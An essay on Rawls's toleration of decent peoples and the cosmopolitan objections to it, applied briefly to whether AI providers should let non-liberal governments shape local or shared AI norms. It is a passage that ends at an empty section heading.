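# Rawls's toleration of decent peoples, its cosmopolitan critics, and who should shape AI norms

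## What is a decent people, and what does tolerating one involve?

In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls (1999) argued that liberal democracies should accept some non-liberal societies, which he called decent, as equal members of the international order, even though these societies do not treat their own members as equal citizens. Philosophers including Charles Beitz, Thomas Pogge and Kok-Chor Tan objected that respecting a society can mean failing to respect the individuals who live in it. The same difficulty now faces any provider, meaning the company or body that trains an AI system and decides how it will behave. If a non-liberal government asks for a system that follows its society's values and the provider agrees, it is unclear whether the provider has respected the government, the society, or the people who will use the system.

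Governments do make such requests. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports that governments want to build "sovereign AI" with the company, and lists reflecting cultural norms and values among the things that make a system locally relevant. The company has a pilot for students in Estonia, a liberal democracy, and *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti 2026) describes another version for the government of the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy. OpenAI also limits localisation, which may affect language or tone, for example, but may not change the substance or balance of the facts. AI norms are rules and defaults of this kind, about what an AI system says, refuses, assumes or does. Rawls did not write about them, and few writers on AI use his book directly, so applying his categories to AI goes beyond anything that he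 or his critics argued. It also depends on the exact content of those categories, which are narrower than the everyday words he chose for them.

### Peoples and states

Rawls uses "people" to mean a society with a common government, shared sympathies and a moral character. He first describes these features for liberal peoples (pp. 23–25). Voters control the government, which protects their fundamental interests. Citizens have what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies" and hold firmly to a conception of right and justice. The sympathies need not come from a single language or history, since conquest and immigration have mixed the populations of most modern democracies. Rawls starts from the simple case and hopes that the principles can be extended to harder ones. A decent people also has a government, a culture and a moral character, but its government is not a constitutional democracy.

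Theorists of international politics have usually pictured states as acting only on their interests, chiefly power, wealth and prestige. Older international law gave states a right to go to war in pursuit of policy and wide freedom in how they treated the people within their borders. Rawls denies both powers to peoples (pp. 25–27). He calls an actor rational if it pursues its own ends effectively, and reasonable if it offers others fair terms and keeps to them even when breaking them would benefit it (p. 35). A people is both rational and reasonable, while the traditional state is only rational.

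Peoples also want recognition. Rawls borrows Rousseau's term *amour-propre* for the self-respect that a people draws from its history and achievements, and that leads it to insist on equal treatment by others. A people differs from a proud and dangerous state because it is ready to grant others the same recognition (pp. 34–35). When a ministry asks a provider for a local AI system, it may be acting for a people or for a ruling group with its own interests. Rawls's argument about respect for peoples can apply only in the first case.

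The Law of Peoples, which gives Rawls's book its title, is a set of political principles for judging international law and practice. Rawls lists eight (p. 37). Among other things, peoples are free, independent and equal, and they are to keep treaties, refrain from intervention, fight only in self-defence, honour human rights and assist societies that live under unfavourable conditions. All peoples that follow these principles in their dealings with each other make up the Society of Peoples.

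### Five kinds of society

Rawls sorts societies into five kinds, and how liberal and decent peoples should treat a society depends on its kind (pp. 4, 63, 90–93, 105–106).

| Kind of society | What marks it out | How liberal and decent peoples should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal peoples | Constitutional democracy, with equal basic rights for citizens | As equal members of the Society of Peoples |
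| Decent peoples | Peaceful; they secure a short list of human rights and consult their members, though not as equal citizens | As equal members of the Society of Peoples |
| Outlaw states | They refuse to comply with the Law of Peoples, by waging war for their own interests or by violating human rights | With criticism, pressure and sanctions, and in grave cases intervention |
| Burdened societies | Not aggressive, but without the traditions, the skills and often the resources that a liberal or decent order needs | With assistance, until they can manage their own affairs |
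| Benevolent absolutisms | They honour human rights but give their members no meaningful role in political decisions | As societies with a right to defend themselves, though not as well-ordered ones |

Rawls calls both liberal and decent peoples "well-ordered". A state that threatens no neighbour but persecutes a minority at home is still an outlaw state (p. 90). A society with little wealth is not necessarily a burdened society, because Rawls thinks it can be well-ordered if its political culture is sound (p. 106). Benevolent absolutisms most resemble decent peoples. They too may be peaceful and respect human rights, but they have no arrangement for their members to take part in political decisions.

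All five are idealised types. Rawls concedes that if the standards are set very high, neither decent peoples nor reasonably just democratic ones exist, and some democracies merely come closer than others (p. 75). He describes only one variety of decent people, the "decent hierarchical" kind, but allows that there may be others. In an earlier lecture, also titled *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1993) wrote of "well-ordered hierarchical societies" and called both these societies and their system of consultation just. In the book he calls them "decent", which is weaker praise, and says that such a society does not treat its own members justly as free and equal citizens (p. 83).

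### What toleration requires

For Rawls, toleration between peoples has two parts (p. 59). Liberal peoples refrain from using military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a society change its ways. They also recognise the society as an equal participating member, in good standing, of the Society of Peoples. Membership carries obligations as well as rights, including a duty to give other peoples public reasons for one's actions. The everyday sense of toleration, putting up with something, covers only the first part.

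A society can be entitled to restraint from others without being entitled to recognition as an equal. According to Rawls, a society that fulfils human rights is thereby safe from forceful intervention, which includes diplomatic and economic sanctions (p. 80). A benevolent absolutism that honours those rights would seem to qualify for this protection, but not for equal standing, because it is not well-ordered. Rawls does not apply this distinction to AI. If we do, restraint resembles letting a society settle its local norms, which apply only to AI systems used within it, and recognition resembles giving it a say over shared norms, which apply to AI systems wherever people use them. A provider could let a society settle its local norms while refusing it a say over shared ones.

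Liberal peoples can tolerate a decent people without approving of it. They keep the right to criticise (p. 84), and Rawls himself believes that liberal democracy is superior to other forms of society (p. 62). He objects to pressure by governments, chiefly because he thinks peoples must maintain respect for one another. In his view, a liberal government should not even pay other peoples to become more liberal, although private individuals may raise money for the purpose and a decent people may ask for a loan to reform itself (pp. 84–85).

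### The criteria of decency

Rawls sets out and explains his criteria for decency without deriving them from a definition. He leaves readers to judge whether a society that meets them deserves acceptance, and conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society, though not all, will say it does (p. 67).

One criterion of decency is that a people has no aggressive aims and pursues its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means (p. 64). It may have an official religion that shapes its government and policies. It may also seek wider influence, as long as it respects the independence of other societies and their religious and civil liberties. Rawls contrasts this with the European religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

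The remaining criterion concerns the legal order at home, and it has several parts. The law must secure for every member the human rights minimum, the short list of rights that Rawls requires of every society in good standing. He names these items (p. 65):

- the right to life, including the means of subsistence and security;
- the right to liberty, which covers freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought;
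- the right to personal property;
- formal equality, which means that the law treats similar cases similarly.

Rawls's list of human rights is not exhaustive. He introduces it with the word "among", and later adds the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide (p. 79). In a footnote he compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and accepts Articles 3 to 18 as human rights proper, "pending certain questions of interpretation" (p. 80). Those articles include the right to a fair trial and freedom of movement, so the minimum is fuller than the four headings suggest. The range he accepts leaves out Article 19, on freedom of expression, and Article 21, on taking part in government. He classes Article 1, under which all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, as a liberal aspiration. Whether the list is too short is one of the main disputes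 about the book.

Liberty of conscience is the requirement that allows the most leeway. Every member must have a sufficient measure of it, but not necessarily an equal one. One religion may enjoy privileges, and the state may close certain offices to everyone outside that religion (pp. 65, 74). Rawls permits this inequality only if no religion is persecuted or denied the civic and social conditions for practising in peace and without fear. A decent people must also allow and assist emigration (p. 74).

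Rawls argues that these rights are necessary conditions of any social cooperation. Where a regime regularly violates them, people obey only because they are forced to, as slaves do, and there is no cooperation. He does not derive the rights from the equal worth of persons or from moral powers that all human beings share, because he thinks many decent peoples might reject such premises as liberal or peculiar to the West (p. 68).

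The law must also impose real moral duties on everyone in the territory (pp. 65–66), a condition Rawls takes, with changes, from the legal theorist Philip Soper. Members can see their legal duties as fitting an idea of justice that they understand and share, which Rawls calls a common good idea of justice. They can therefore recognise the law as an obligation and not just a command backed by force. They may see themselves first as responsible members of a group, with duties that come with their place in it, and need not think of themselves as free and equal citizens.

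Finally, judges and other officials must sincerely believe that a common good idea of justice guides the law, and the belief must not be unreasonable (pp. 66–67). It would be unreasonable if the state systematically violated the rights that this idea assigns to everyone. For Rawls, officials show good faith by their willingness to defend the society's injunctions publicly in the courts. A foreign government or a provider has no access to what officials privately believe, but it could at least check whether they give such public justifications.

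### The consultation hierarchy

The consultation hierarchy is the part of a decent people's legal order that distinguishes it from a benevolent absolutism. It is the set of bodies through which groups, rather than individual voters, put their views to the government and receive reasons in reply. Every person belongs to a group, and each group is represented by a body in the hierarchy. Rawls sketches, without adopting, a defence that such a society might offer, which he takes from Hegel. It holds that citizens who vote as individuals tend to narrow their interests to their private economic concerns, while those who vote as members of a group take account of the broader interests of political life (pp. 72–73).

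Members have a right to dissent at some point in the procedure, often when their group selects its representatives (p. 72). The government must take the dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply. Officials may not dismiss objectors as incompetent or unable to understand; in Rawls's terms, a regime that did so would be paternalistic, and its consultation would not be decent. Objectors don't have to accept the answer. They may protest again if they explain why they are still dissatisfied, and officials then owe them a fuller reply. However, dissent must stay within the basic framework of the society's common good idea of justice. This rule clearly protects someone who argues that a policy misapplies that idea, but it is less clear whether it protects someone who rejects the idea itself, for example by arguing that the state should have no official religion.

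Rawls knows that consultation can be a sham. He notes that rulers in Islamic political history often consulted their subjects to obtain a commitment of loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition was (p. 72). He also recognizes that a group's spokesmen can fail some of its members. Where a society has long oppressed women, for instance, he suggests that a majority of the body representing women might be women whose rights it has violated (p. 75).

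To show that all this can hang together, he invents a country. Kazanistan is an idealised Muslim people with no separation of church and state (pp. 75–78). Only Muslims may hold the upper political and judicial offices. Other religions may practise without fear, and apart from access to those offices their members keep most civic rights. They may also serve in the higher ranks of the armed forces, a policy meant to strengthen their loyalty. The country's theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty, and its rulers have not sought an empire. Its consultation hierarchy meets six guidelines fairly closely (p. 77):

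1. The government consults all groups.
2. Each member of the people belongs to a group.
3. The body that represents a group contains at least some of the group's own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers, who make the final decision, weigh the views and claims of every body, and judges and other officials must be ready to explain and justify the outcome.
5. The decision follows a conception of the country's special priorities, such as establishing a decent and rational Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
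6. These priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the terms of that scheme are fair and explicit.

The first three guidelines ensure that the rulers hear every group's fundamental interests. The fourth shows how much power the groups then have. Consultation may influence the outcome, in Rawls's words, but the rulers decide, and he does not say how they come to office or how anyone could remove them. Non-Muslims can contribute to the discussion but cannot join those who make the final decision. The right to a reply does have some force in Rawls's example. He imagines that dissent in Kazanistan has led to important reforms in the rights and role of women, after the judiciary agreed that existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of justice (p. 78).

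Rawls claims that Kazanistan is decent, though not perfectly just, and that something like it could exist. He cites the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a partial precedent (pp. 76, 78). Some writers hold that only full democratic rights prevent human rights violations in practice. Rawls allows that this may well be true, but says he is asking the conceptual question of whether we can imagine such a society and whether we should tolerate it if it existed (p. 75).

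### How liberal and decent peoples come to share principles

Rawls still has to show that a society like Kazanistan would accept the same Law of Peoples as a liberal democracy. To do so, he uses the original position, a thought experiment in which representatives choose principles without knowing which particular party they represent. This keeps the choice fair because they cannot tailor the principles to favor that party. He uses the device three times (p. 70).

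Rawls first uses the original position within a liberal society, where the parties represent free and equal citizens and choose principles of justice for that society's main institutions. Next, representatives of liberal peoples choose principles for relations among peoples, without knowing the size of their people's territory or population, its relative strength, or the extent of its natural resources (pp. 32–33). Representatives of decent peoples then face the same choice, and Rawls argues that they would adopt the same eight principles. Decent peoples do not wage aggressive war, and their representatives want security and independence, see the benefits of trade and of help in time of need, and care about the human rights and the good of those they represent (p. 69).

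Rawls does not use the original position for a decent people's domestic institutions, because he regards an original position argument about domestic justice as a liberal idea that does not apply there. As a result, no one at any stage of the procedure represents the individual members of a decent people as free and equal persons.

A comprehensive doctrine is a religious, philosophical or moral view of life as a whole, such as Catholicism or Kant's ethics. Reasonable citizens, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains, each have such a doctrine but will not impose it on others who are also looking for mutually acceptable rules, because they accept that people of good will can disagree about the deepest questions. When people with different doctrines accept the same principles, each for their own reasons, they have reached an overlapping consensus. Rawls uses this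 idea to explain how a liberal society can be stable without a common faith (pp. 16, 32). Peoples can also agree for different reasons. The rulers of Kazanistan tolerate other religions because their doctrine teaches that God wills religious differences and that only God may punish wrong belief (p. 76), while a liberal people supports toleration because of its political ideas about free and equal citizens.

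Cosmopolitanism here is the moral view that individual persons are the ultimate units of concern and that all count equally. Rawls reads Beitz and Pogge as starting from a single global original position, in which the parties would give all persons equal basic rights and liberties (p. 82). He rejects that starting point because he thinks it simply assumes that only a liberal democratic society can be acceptable (pp. 82–83).

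## Why does Rawls think liberal peoples should tolerate decent ones?

Rawls wrote *The Law of Peoples* to work out what the foreign policy of a liberal people should be (p. 83). Readers can forget this in the pages on Kazanistan, which look like advice to non-liberal societies on how to organise themselves. He says he considers decent peoples "not to prescribe principles of justice for them", but to make sure that liberal principles of foreign policy are also reasonable from a decent, non-liberal point of view (p. 58). Liberals have reason to want this assurance because they themselves believe that anyone who proposes terms of cooperation must think it reasonable for the others to accept them (p. 57).

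Liberals carry out this check on themselves. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, notes that Rawls hardly considers why decent peoples should tolerate liberal ones, whose members they may regard as unbelievers. She offers some reasons on his behalf: decent peoples also want a stable international order, they gain from cooperation, and they have no reason to refuse it if liberal peoples respect them.

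Rawls makes most of his case for toleration in only four pages (pp. 59–62) and clarifies some of it later (pp. 82–88). One of his arguments is that, just as a liberal society respects its citizens' comprehensive doctrines within limits, a liberal people should accept non-liberal societies within limits. Whether this comparison holds depends on how closely a system of government resembles a citizen's beliefs, but his other arguments do not rely on it.

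### The burden of proof

Rawls imagines an opponent who thinks that liberal peoples need no idea of toleration (p. 60). The opponent argues that non-liberal societies fail to treat persons as truly free and equal, although those persons have all the powers of reason, intellect and moral feeling, and that such societies are therefore always open to some form of sanction, whether political, economic or even military. Liberal foreign policy would then aim to make every society more liberal until all were liberal.

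Rawls italicizes "therefore" because he objects to the inference, not to the premise that non-liberal societies treat their members unequally. Even if a society is unjust by liberal standards, outsiders still need a Law of Peoples to determine what they may do about it, and the opponent assumes the answer before working one out. Rawls makes the same objection to the global original position, which he attributes to Beitz and Pogge (pp. 82–83).

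This argument removes a presumption against decent peoples without creating one in their favour. Beitz replied that Rawls also assumes what he should prove. He argues that any good reasons for toleration should emerge from the theory, but Rawls starts from a generous attitude to non-liberal cultures. Jenkins (2005), in *Being Liberal Abroad*, defends Rawls by arguing that Beitz's starting point is no more neutral. If the parties represent persons whom we already take to be free and equal in the liberal sense, they will choose principles that no non-liberal society could accept. She adds that in his domestic theory, too, Rawls decides which doctrines are reasonable without using the original position.

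If Jenkins is right, neither side can win by appealing to its starting point, and each must defend that starting point on other grounds. The two sides also disagree less than Rawls and the opponent he imagines. As Jenkins points out, Pogge wrote that a liberal world order must leave room for certain non-liberal regimes. The two sides disagree about which regimes these are and what leaving room for them involves.

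### Respect between peoples

Rawls holds that one people needs strong reasons to deny respect to another people and its members (p. 61). A decent people by definition secures human rights, consults its members and answers dissent, so it gives no such reason. If liberal peoples still refuse to respect it, they may wound the self-respect of both the people and its individual members, which may cause great bitterness and resentment.

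Rawls regards mutual respect as an essential part of the Society of Peoples, so contempt on one side and resentment on the other would damage the conditions of living together for all peoples (p. 62). He therefore objects even to fairly mild pressure. He thinks an organisation like the United Nations should not offer its members incentives to become more liberal, because that would lead to serious conflicts among them, and that an international fund giving special priority to loans for liberal reform might also set liberal and decent peoples against each other (pp. 84–85).

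Rawls also says that sanctions would be wrong even without the risk of error, miscalculation and arrogance, because decent peoples have institutions that deserve respect (pp. 83–84). Williams (2021), in *Beyond Democracy Promotion*, draws on the philosopher David Reidy to distinguish two kinds of respect. One is respect for persons. Members of a decent people can already express their views and press for reform, so outsiders who push them to change treat them as if they could not decide for themselves. The other is respect for the people as a collective agent, whose decisions other peoples should accept just as they expect their own decisions to be accepted.

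These considerations are stronger reasons against some measures than against others. An embargo punishes a society, while a government can turn down an offer of money. Jenkins defends Rawls but has concerns about how he rules out all such measures as a group. The prospect of resentment seems to justify excluding only measures that a people could reasonably resent. Rawls would need to show that a people could reasonably resent an open offer of help with reform, and his remark that liberal foreign policy should not "take on the appearance of being coercive" (p. 85) does not settle the matter.

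A harder problem is that some members of a decent people reject its institutions. The legal theorist Bruce Ackerman, whom Förster quotes, wrote that there is "no Islamic nation without a woman who insists on equal rights", and asked why liberals should side with her oppressors. Tan objects that toleration fails such dissenters, since liberal governments are not allowed even to take sides. Andrew Kuper argues that a liberal order that recognises a decent hierarchical regime as sufficiently just takes part in denying dissenters freedom and equality. Foreign governments may hurt a woman's self-respect more by honouring the institutions that subordinate her than by criticising them.

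Research on diplomacy suggests that official attention can help rulers against their opponents. Malis and Smith (2021), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, assume that a foreign power visits a leader to obtain a later concession, so the visit is worth the effort only if the leader stays in office long enough to deliver it. Because domestic opponents do not know exactly how strong the leader is, they take the visit as a sign that the visitor expects the leader to survive, and are less inclined to mount a challenge. The 2019 version of the paper tests this account with data on US diplomatic visits from 1960 to 2013 and finds strong support for it.

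Rawls wants liberal peoples to recognise a whole society for its institutions. A state visit singles out a leader, often for the sake of a bargain, so it is not toleration in his sense. In practice, however, governments usually express recognition to other governments, whose opponents at home may see it as support for those in power. Liberal peoples could reduce this effect by favouring forms of recognition that do not depend on who is in power, such as membership of common institutions.

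Rawls's defenders argue that dissenters in decent societies have a better position than the critics suggest. Förster replies that dissenters take part in the consultation process and can force the government to justify its decisions. She also cites the philosopher Samuel Freeman, who points out that toleration binds liberal governments but leaves private citizens and associations free to criticise and boycott a decent society. Jenkins stresses that ordinary members of a decent people, not just officials, endorse its institutions, because they have learned to understand them by growing up under them and taking part in them. Liberal peoples who respect these institutions therefore also respect most of the people who live under them. But Jenkins accepts that anyone who objects to the common good idea of justice itself can only emigrate. These members still have allies abroad under toleration,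 but liberal peoples recognise a political order that the members reject.

### Reform from within

Rawls also argues that toleration makes reform more likely. All societies change gradually, and in a decent one dissent may in time change the common good idea of justice (p. 61). He thinks liberal peoples encourage this process by recognising a decent people, and might stifle it by withholding respect. He adds that liberals should have confidence in their convictions, because if liberal democracy really is superior, a decent society that receives due respect "may be more likely, over time" to recognise its advantages and become more liberal by its own choice (p. 62).

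Jenkins reads this argument as resting on a theory of political change. Rawls wants people to live under principles they can endorse, and in his view they acquire a sense of justice by growing up under institutions that express it. A foreign government that uses its power to bring about liberal laws may get them without the support they need to last. Förster adds that people who resent the pressure may come to resent liberal ideals and institutions as well as the countries that promote them.

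Williams applies the argument to Western governments' promotion of democracy abroad since the 1990s, which they increasingly tied to state-building and armed intervention after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He discusses a critique by Chris Lazarus, who argues that nobody can confidently credit these efforts with lasting democratisation and that they provoked a backlash from governments and populations. Lazarus wanted Western governments to promote a more participatory kind of democracy, but Williams thinks they should stop promoting democracy altogether and make decency the baseline of their foreign policy. He thinks this would be safer and may also give those who hope for more democracy in the long run a better chance of getting it. He repeats Reidy's point that today's liberal powers came to their institutions through their own struggles, revolutions and reforms.

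However, some statistical evidence favours pressure. Earlier research had suggested that authoritarian countries become less democratic under sanctions. The Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions* describes a study that used new data to examine sanctions explicitly aimed at improving democracy. The researchers found that these sanctions go together, on average, with higher levels of democracy, although they sometimes have the opposite effect. Pospieszna and Weber found that democratic sanctions by the European Union and the United States are more likely to work when aid bypasses the government. They had argued that aid sent through civil society organisations adds pressure from below to the pressure from above. Aid that goes through the public sector weakens the sanctions' effect.

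Evidence from Iran is closer to what Rawls would expect. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes* reports a machine-learning analysis of nearly two million tweets by more than 1,000 Iranian influencers, tracking how attitudes to the Iranian government changed when the Trump administration imposed sanctions. Comprehensive sanctions led even moderate opponents to rally to the state. When sanctions targeted particular politicians or organisations, the reaction depended on the target. Pressure on a government can therefore reduce support for reformers at home, although attitudes on social media do not show what happened to Iran's institutions.

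None of this research tests Rawls's claim directly. Studies of sanctions do not measure what would have happened if liberal peoples had recognized the same countries as equal members in good standing. They also cover a very mixed group of societies. According to *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure* (2023), about three-quarters of the countries under UN, US and EU sanctions are authoritarian. Kazanistan would probably count as authoritarian, but so would a state that tortures its opponents, and Rawls allows sanctions against such a state. When Förster looked for real societies that meet Rawls's criteria of decency, she found only Oman, Qatar and Singapore, far too few for a statistical comparison.

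The evidence is enough to reject the general view that outside pressure never helps reform. It neither refutes nor supports Rawls's narrower claim about societies whose governments already have to answer dissent, where pressure may add little and cause more resentment. The combination that Pospieszna and Weber found most promising includes official sanctions, which Rawls forbids against decent peoples, and Malis and Smith's results suggest that diplomatic attention may discourage the opponents who could bring about change. Rawls's prediction remains a conjecture, and he is right to word it cautiously.

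Rawls's hope for reform also raises doubt about how sincere his toleration is. Audard (2006), in *Peace or Justice?*, argues that Rawls is open to the charge of cultural imperialism if he expects all peaceful peoples to favour democratic institutions eventually. A decent people might suspect that liberals respect it now only because they think respect is the best way to convert it. Williams sees the ambiguity but answers that proper toleration takes seriously the possibility that a decent system is permanently acceptable. On this reading, Rawls hopes for liberalisation but doesn't make it a condition of respect, so he needs reasons for toleration that would apply even if no reform came.

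### Attachment to a culture

One such reason is the value of belonging to a culture. Rawls believes that some cultures and ways of life are good in themselves, but he relies only on the more modest claim that, other things being equal, it is good for individuals and associations to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public and civic life (p. 61). He concludes that a people should have significant room for self-determination, and that the Society of Peoples should take a loose or confederative form. Decent societies "should have the opportunity to decide their future for themselves" (p. 85).

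Cosmopolitans can accept much of this argument, since the good it appeals to is a good for individuals. The argument also does not depend on any prediction about reform. But it holds only "other things being equal", and someone excluded from part of the culture's civic life, like a non-Muslim in Kazanistan, gains less from that culture.

Attachment to a culture is also different from attachment to a hierarchy. A people could keep its religion, its customs and most of its public life under an elected government. Rawls can reply that if foreigners impose even a better constitution, the members of the society lose the chance to work out their own. That is a good reason to leave change to them, but it gives them no reason to keep their current institutions. The reply is also strongest where members have a real share in deciding, and in Kazanistan the rulers make the final decisions.

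### The injustice that Rawls accepts

Rawls concedes that the world he recommends, with both liberal and decent peoples in it, is not fully just by liberal principles (p. 62). He agrees with those who feel that permitting this injustice, as he calls it, requires strong reasons. Some critics nonetheless write as if he thought that hierarchy is just for the people who live under it.

Rawls thinks the most important reason is to maintain mutual respect among peoples. He says that the Law of Peoples treats this wider background, and the merits of its political climate in encouraging liberal reforms, "as overriding the lack of liberal justice in decent societies" (p. 62). His argument therefore depends partly on the conjecture that recognition encourages reform. If it did not, respect and the peace that depends on it would have to outweigh the injustice by themselves. Everyone gains from good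 relations between peoples, including the citizens of liberal democracies, but only the members of decent peoples go without equal citizenship.

Förster explains this trade-off by reading the book as a theory of international peace and stability first and of justice second. She calls its goal a "decent peace". Rawls believes that constitutional democracies do not go to war with one another because they have no cause to (p. 8). Förster asks whether the same could hold among liberal and decent peoples. She considers the theory behind this extension sound but the evidence rather weak, since she found only three societies to examine.

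Rawls's remarks partly support her reading. He separates the political case for intervening in another society, which must use reasons that all peoples can share, from the moral or religious case that citizens might make from their own comprehensive doctrines. He thinks peace among different kinds of society can be stable only if the political case prevails (p. 84).

But peace gives liberal peoples a reason only to refrain from sanctions, and that reason applies equally to a benevolent absolutism. To explain why liberal peoples should also treat decent peoples as equals, Rawls has to rely on the claim that decent peoples' institutions deserve respect, above all those for consulting their members.

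Audard thinks Rawls never makes the relation between peace and justice clear enough. She cites Stanley Hoffmann, who thought in a 1995 review that the agreement Rawls describes is really a *modus vivendi*, a practical arrangement between societies with quite different models of political life. Williams rejects that description because Rawls wants peoples to keep to the terms out of mutual respect, not because the balance of power favours them. Audard thinks Rawls should limit his claims more sharply, even though this would bring him close to the political realism he set out to avoid.

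## Can peoples be tolerated on the same grounds as citizens' beliefs?

Rawls presents toleration between peoples as an extension of a principle that liberals already apply at home, not as a bargain for peace. A liberal state respects its citizens' comprehensive doctrines, including nonliberal ones, as long as citizens pursue them in ways compatible with a reasonable political conception of justice (p. 59). Liberal peoples should likewise respect a decent society as long as it keeps to the Law of Peoples. If the comparison holds, liberals who respect a hierarchical church in their own country have no good reason to refuse Kazanistan equal standing.

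Tan's doctoral thesis, *Toleration, Diversity and Global Justice* (1998), called the comparison "deeply flawed" in a chapter on Rawls's 1993 lecture. He published the chapter that same year as an article, *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*. After Rawls's book came out, Tan returned to the objection in a book with the same title as the thesis (2000), in *International Toleration* (2005), and in *The Problem of Decent Peoples* (2006).

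### What liberals tolerate at home

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls traces citizens' disagreements about religion and morality to mixed evidence and different experiences of life, and concludes that a state should not impose one answer, even a liberal one. Comprehensive liberals, such as Kant and Mill, value autonomy, the capacity to examine and revise one's aims, as an ideal for the whole of life. Political liberals, such as Rawls, ask citizens to accept autonomy only in politics and let them decide what place it has in the rest of their lives.

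A church that reserves its offices for men can therefore count as reasonable in Rawls's sense, provided it accepts that its members may vote, take public jobs and leave the church without penalty. A political party that wanted to reserve public office for men would be unreasonable, and a liberal state could oppose and contain it.

Tan builds his objection on this boundary. Liberals can be neutral between ways of life only because they are not neutral between political systems. Someone has to maintain the institutions that leave people free to live in different ways. A liberal who was also neutral about institutions would have no ground for defending neutrality itself. But Rawls asks liberals to tolerate abroad what they resist at home. A party in a liberal democracy that proposed Kazanistan's religious test for high office would fall outside the limits of toleration.

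In the 1993 lecture, Rawls gave as one reason for lowering the standard that treating all persons everywhere as free and equal would make the basis of the Law of Peoples "too narrow". Tan asks what is wrong with a narrow basis. Rawls cannot say that liberal toleration rules out a narrow basis, since liberals do not tolerate non-liberal politics in their own societies. If he says instead that decent peoples would reject it, he has adjusted his principles to obtain their agreement, the kind of compromise he wants to avoid.

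### What protects the individual

Tan also compares the people who live under each kind of institution. A woman in a hierarchical church is a citizen of a liberal state, so she can vote for laws that may affect the church, and she can leave it and keep all her civil rights. Her children learn at school about their rights as citizens. Rawls supports these lessons only for political reasons, but accepts with some regret that they may lead some children to a liberal outlook on life as a whole.

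A decent people is not part of a larger liberal state, so a woman in one has no vote in a wider democracy that could press her government to reform. There is no international school system, and her government may censor foreign books and films because freedom of expression is not on Rawls's list of human rights.

The right to emigrate gives a member of a decent people less than the right to leave a church. No other people has a duty to admit her, and Rawls grants peoples at least a qualified right to limit immigration (p. 39). International law protects refugees with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Tan points out that a decent people does not persecute its members, so someone who merely lacks equal rights there would not qualify. Even if another country took her in, she would have to leave behind the language and culture she grew up with, and Rawls called leaving one's country "a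 grave step".

Affolter (2010), in *Tolerance as a Moral and Political Virtue*, defends Rawls by arguing that the right to emigrate also constrains how a government can treat those who stay. A government that must let people leave whenever another country will take them cannot run an economy that would collapse without the labour of an exploited minority. This constraint is weak if no other country will admit them, and it applies only to exploitation. Kazanistan could lose all its non-Muslims and still function, so the right to emigrate gives its rulers no reason to open the upper offices to them.

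Rawls's defenders can give a better answer by pointing to the consultation hierarchy. A decent people must consult its members and answer their objections, which a liberal state does not require of a church. This stricter internal requirement partly makes up for the lack of outside protection. Tan doubts that it makes up for much, because he thinks someone who rejects a caste system will hardly accept a procedure in which caste decides how she may object.

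### A fault in the comparison or in political liberalism?

Tan thinks the international case reveals a fault that political liberalism already has at home. He therefore disagrees that Rawls should simply have applied it more strictly abroad.

Political liberals tolerate groups that give their members little freedom, but they also care about the freedom of the people in every group who want more of it. In a liberal society, both commitments are easier to honour because members can vote and leave the group, and liberal schools influence them. Tan thinks this is a matter of luck and only partly resolves the conflict. Members of non-liberal groups care about how a law affects their way of life, whatever the state's reasons for it. They would therefore have no reason to prefer political liberalism if its laws changed their groups as much as those of comprehensive liberalism would. Rawls recommends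 political liberalism because such groups can accept it, so he must expect its laws to leave some groups much as they are and some dissenters without help. Abroad, the conflict is more obvious because these mitigating conditions are absent. Tan concludes that liberals should put individual autonomy before toleration, as comprehensive liberals do.

The argument about the effects of laws is good, but the protections at home are not luck. Tan himself cites a passage in *Political Liberalism* where Rawls says that associations may offer their members different terms because those members already have the status of free and equal citizens. Rawls tolerates a hierarchical church because the state guarantees its members this status. This makes his domestic theory sounder than Tan allows, but it also makes extending the theory abroad more doubtful, because the guarantee is missing there. Critics can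 therefore reject the comparison without rejecting political liberalism, and their case is stronger if they do so. *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples* (Shang 2021) quotes a more cautious claim from Tan's 2006 chapter, that the Law of Peoples may leave political liberalism "more contingent and contextual" than Rawls would want.

### Non-liberals on either side of a border

Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, thought that the need to accommodate decent societies was Rawls's most promising explanation for the differences between his domestic and international theories, but asked why non-liberals at home are not accommodated too. Suppose that a religious minority in one region of a liberal democracy wants to govern the region as Kazanistan governs itself, with human rights and consultation but with the upper offices reserved for its own members. Rawls's liberal state would refuse,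 yet if the region had become a separate country long ago, he would want liberal peoples to recognise it as an equal. Rawls also treats existing boundaries as given and their origins as irrelevant, as Tan notes, so it is hard to see how a boundary could make so much difference.

In *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, Maffettone (2015) summarises an answer that Thomas Porter proposed in 2012 and considers it strong. On Porter's reading, the comparison rests on the principle that liberals owe a justification to non-liberals who are willing to comply, for the right reasons, with a liberal conception of justice. The difference between a system of government and a belief therefore does not matter. Believers who accept a liberal constitution meet the condition at home, and decent peoples who accept the Law of Peoples meet it abroad. Unlike the minority in the example,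 Kazanistan accepts the terms that apply to it.

This removes the appearance of a double standard. It also gives Rawls what Tan said he lacked, a principled reason for wanting terms that decent peoples can accept. But it takes the content of those terms for granted. If the Law of Peoples required equal citizenship, Kazanistan would reject it and be in the same position as the minority. Rawls needs a further reason why the terms between peoples should require less than the terms between citizens.

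### Judging without intervening

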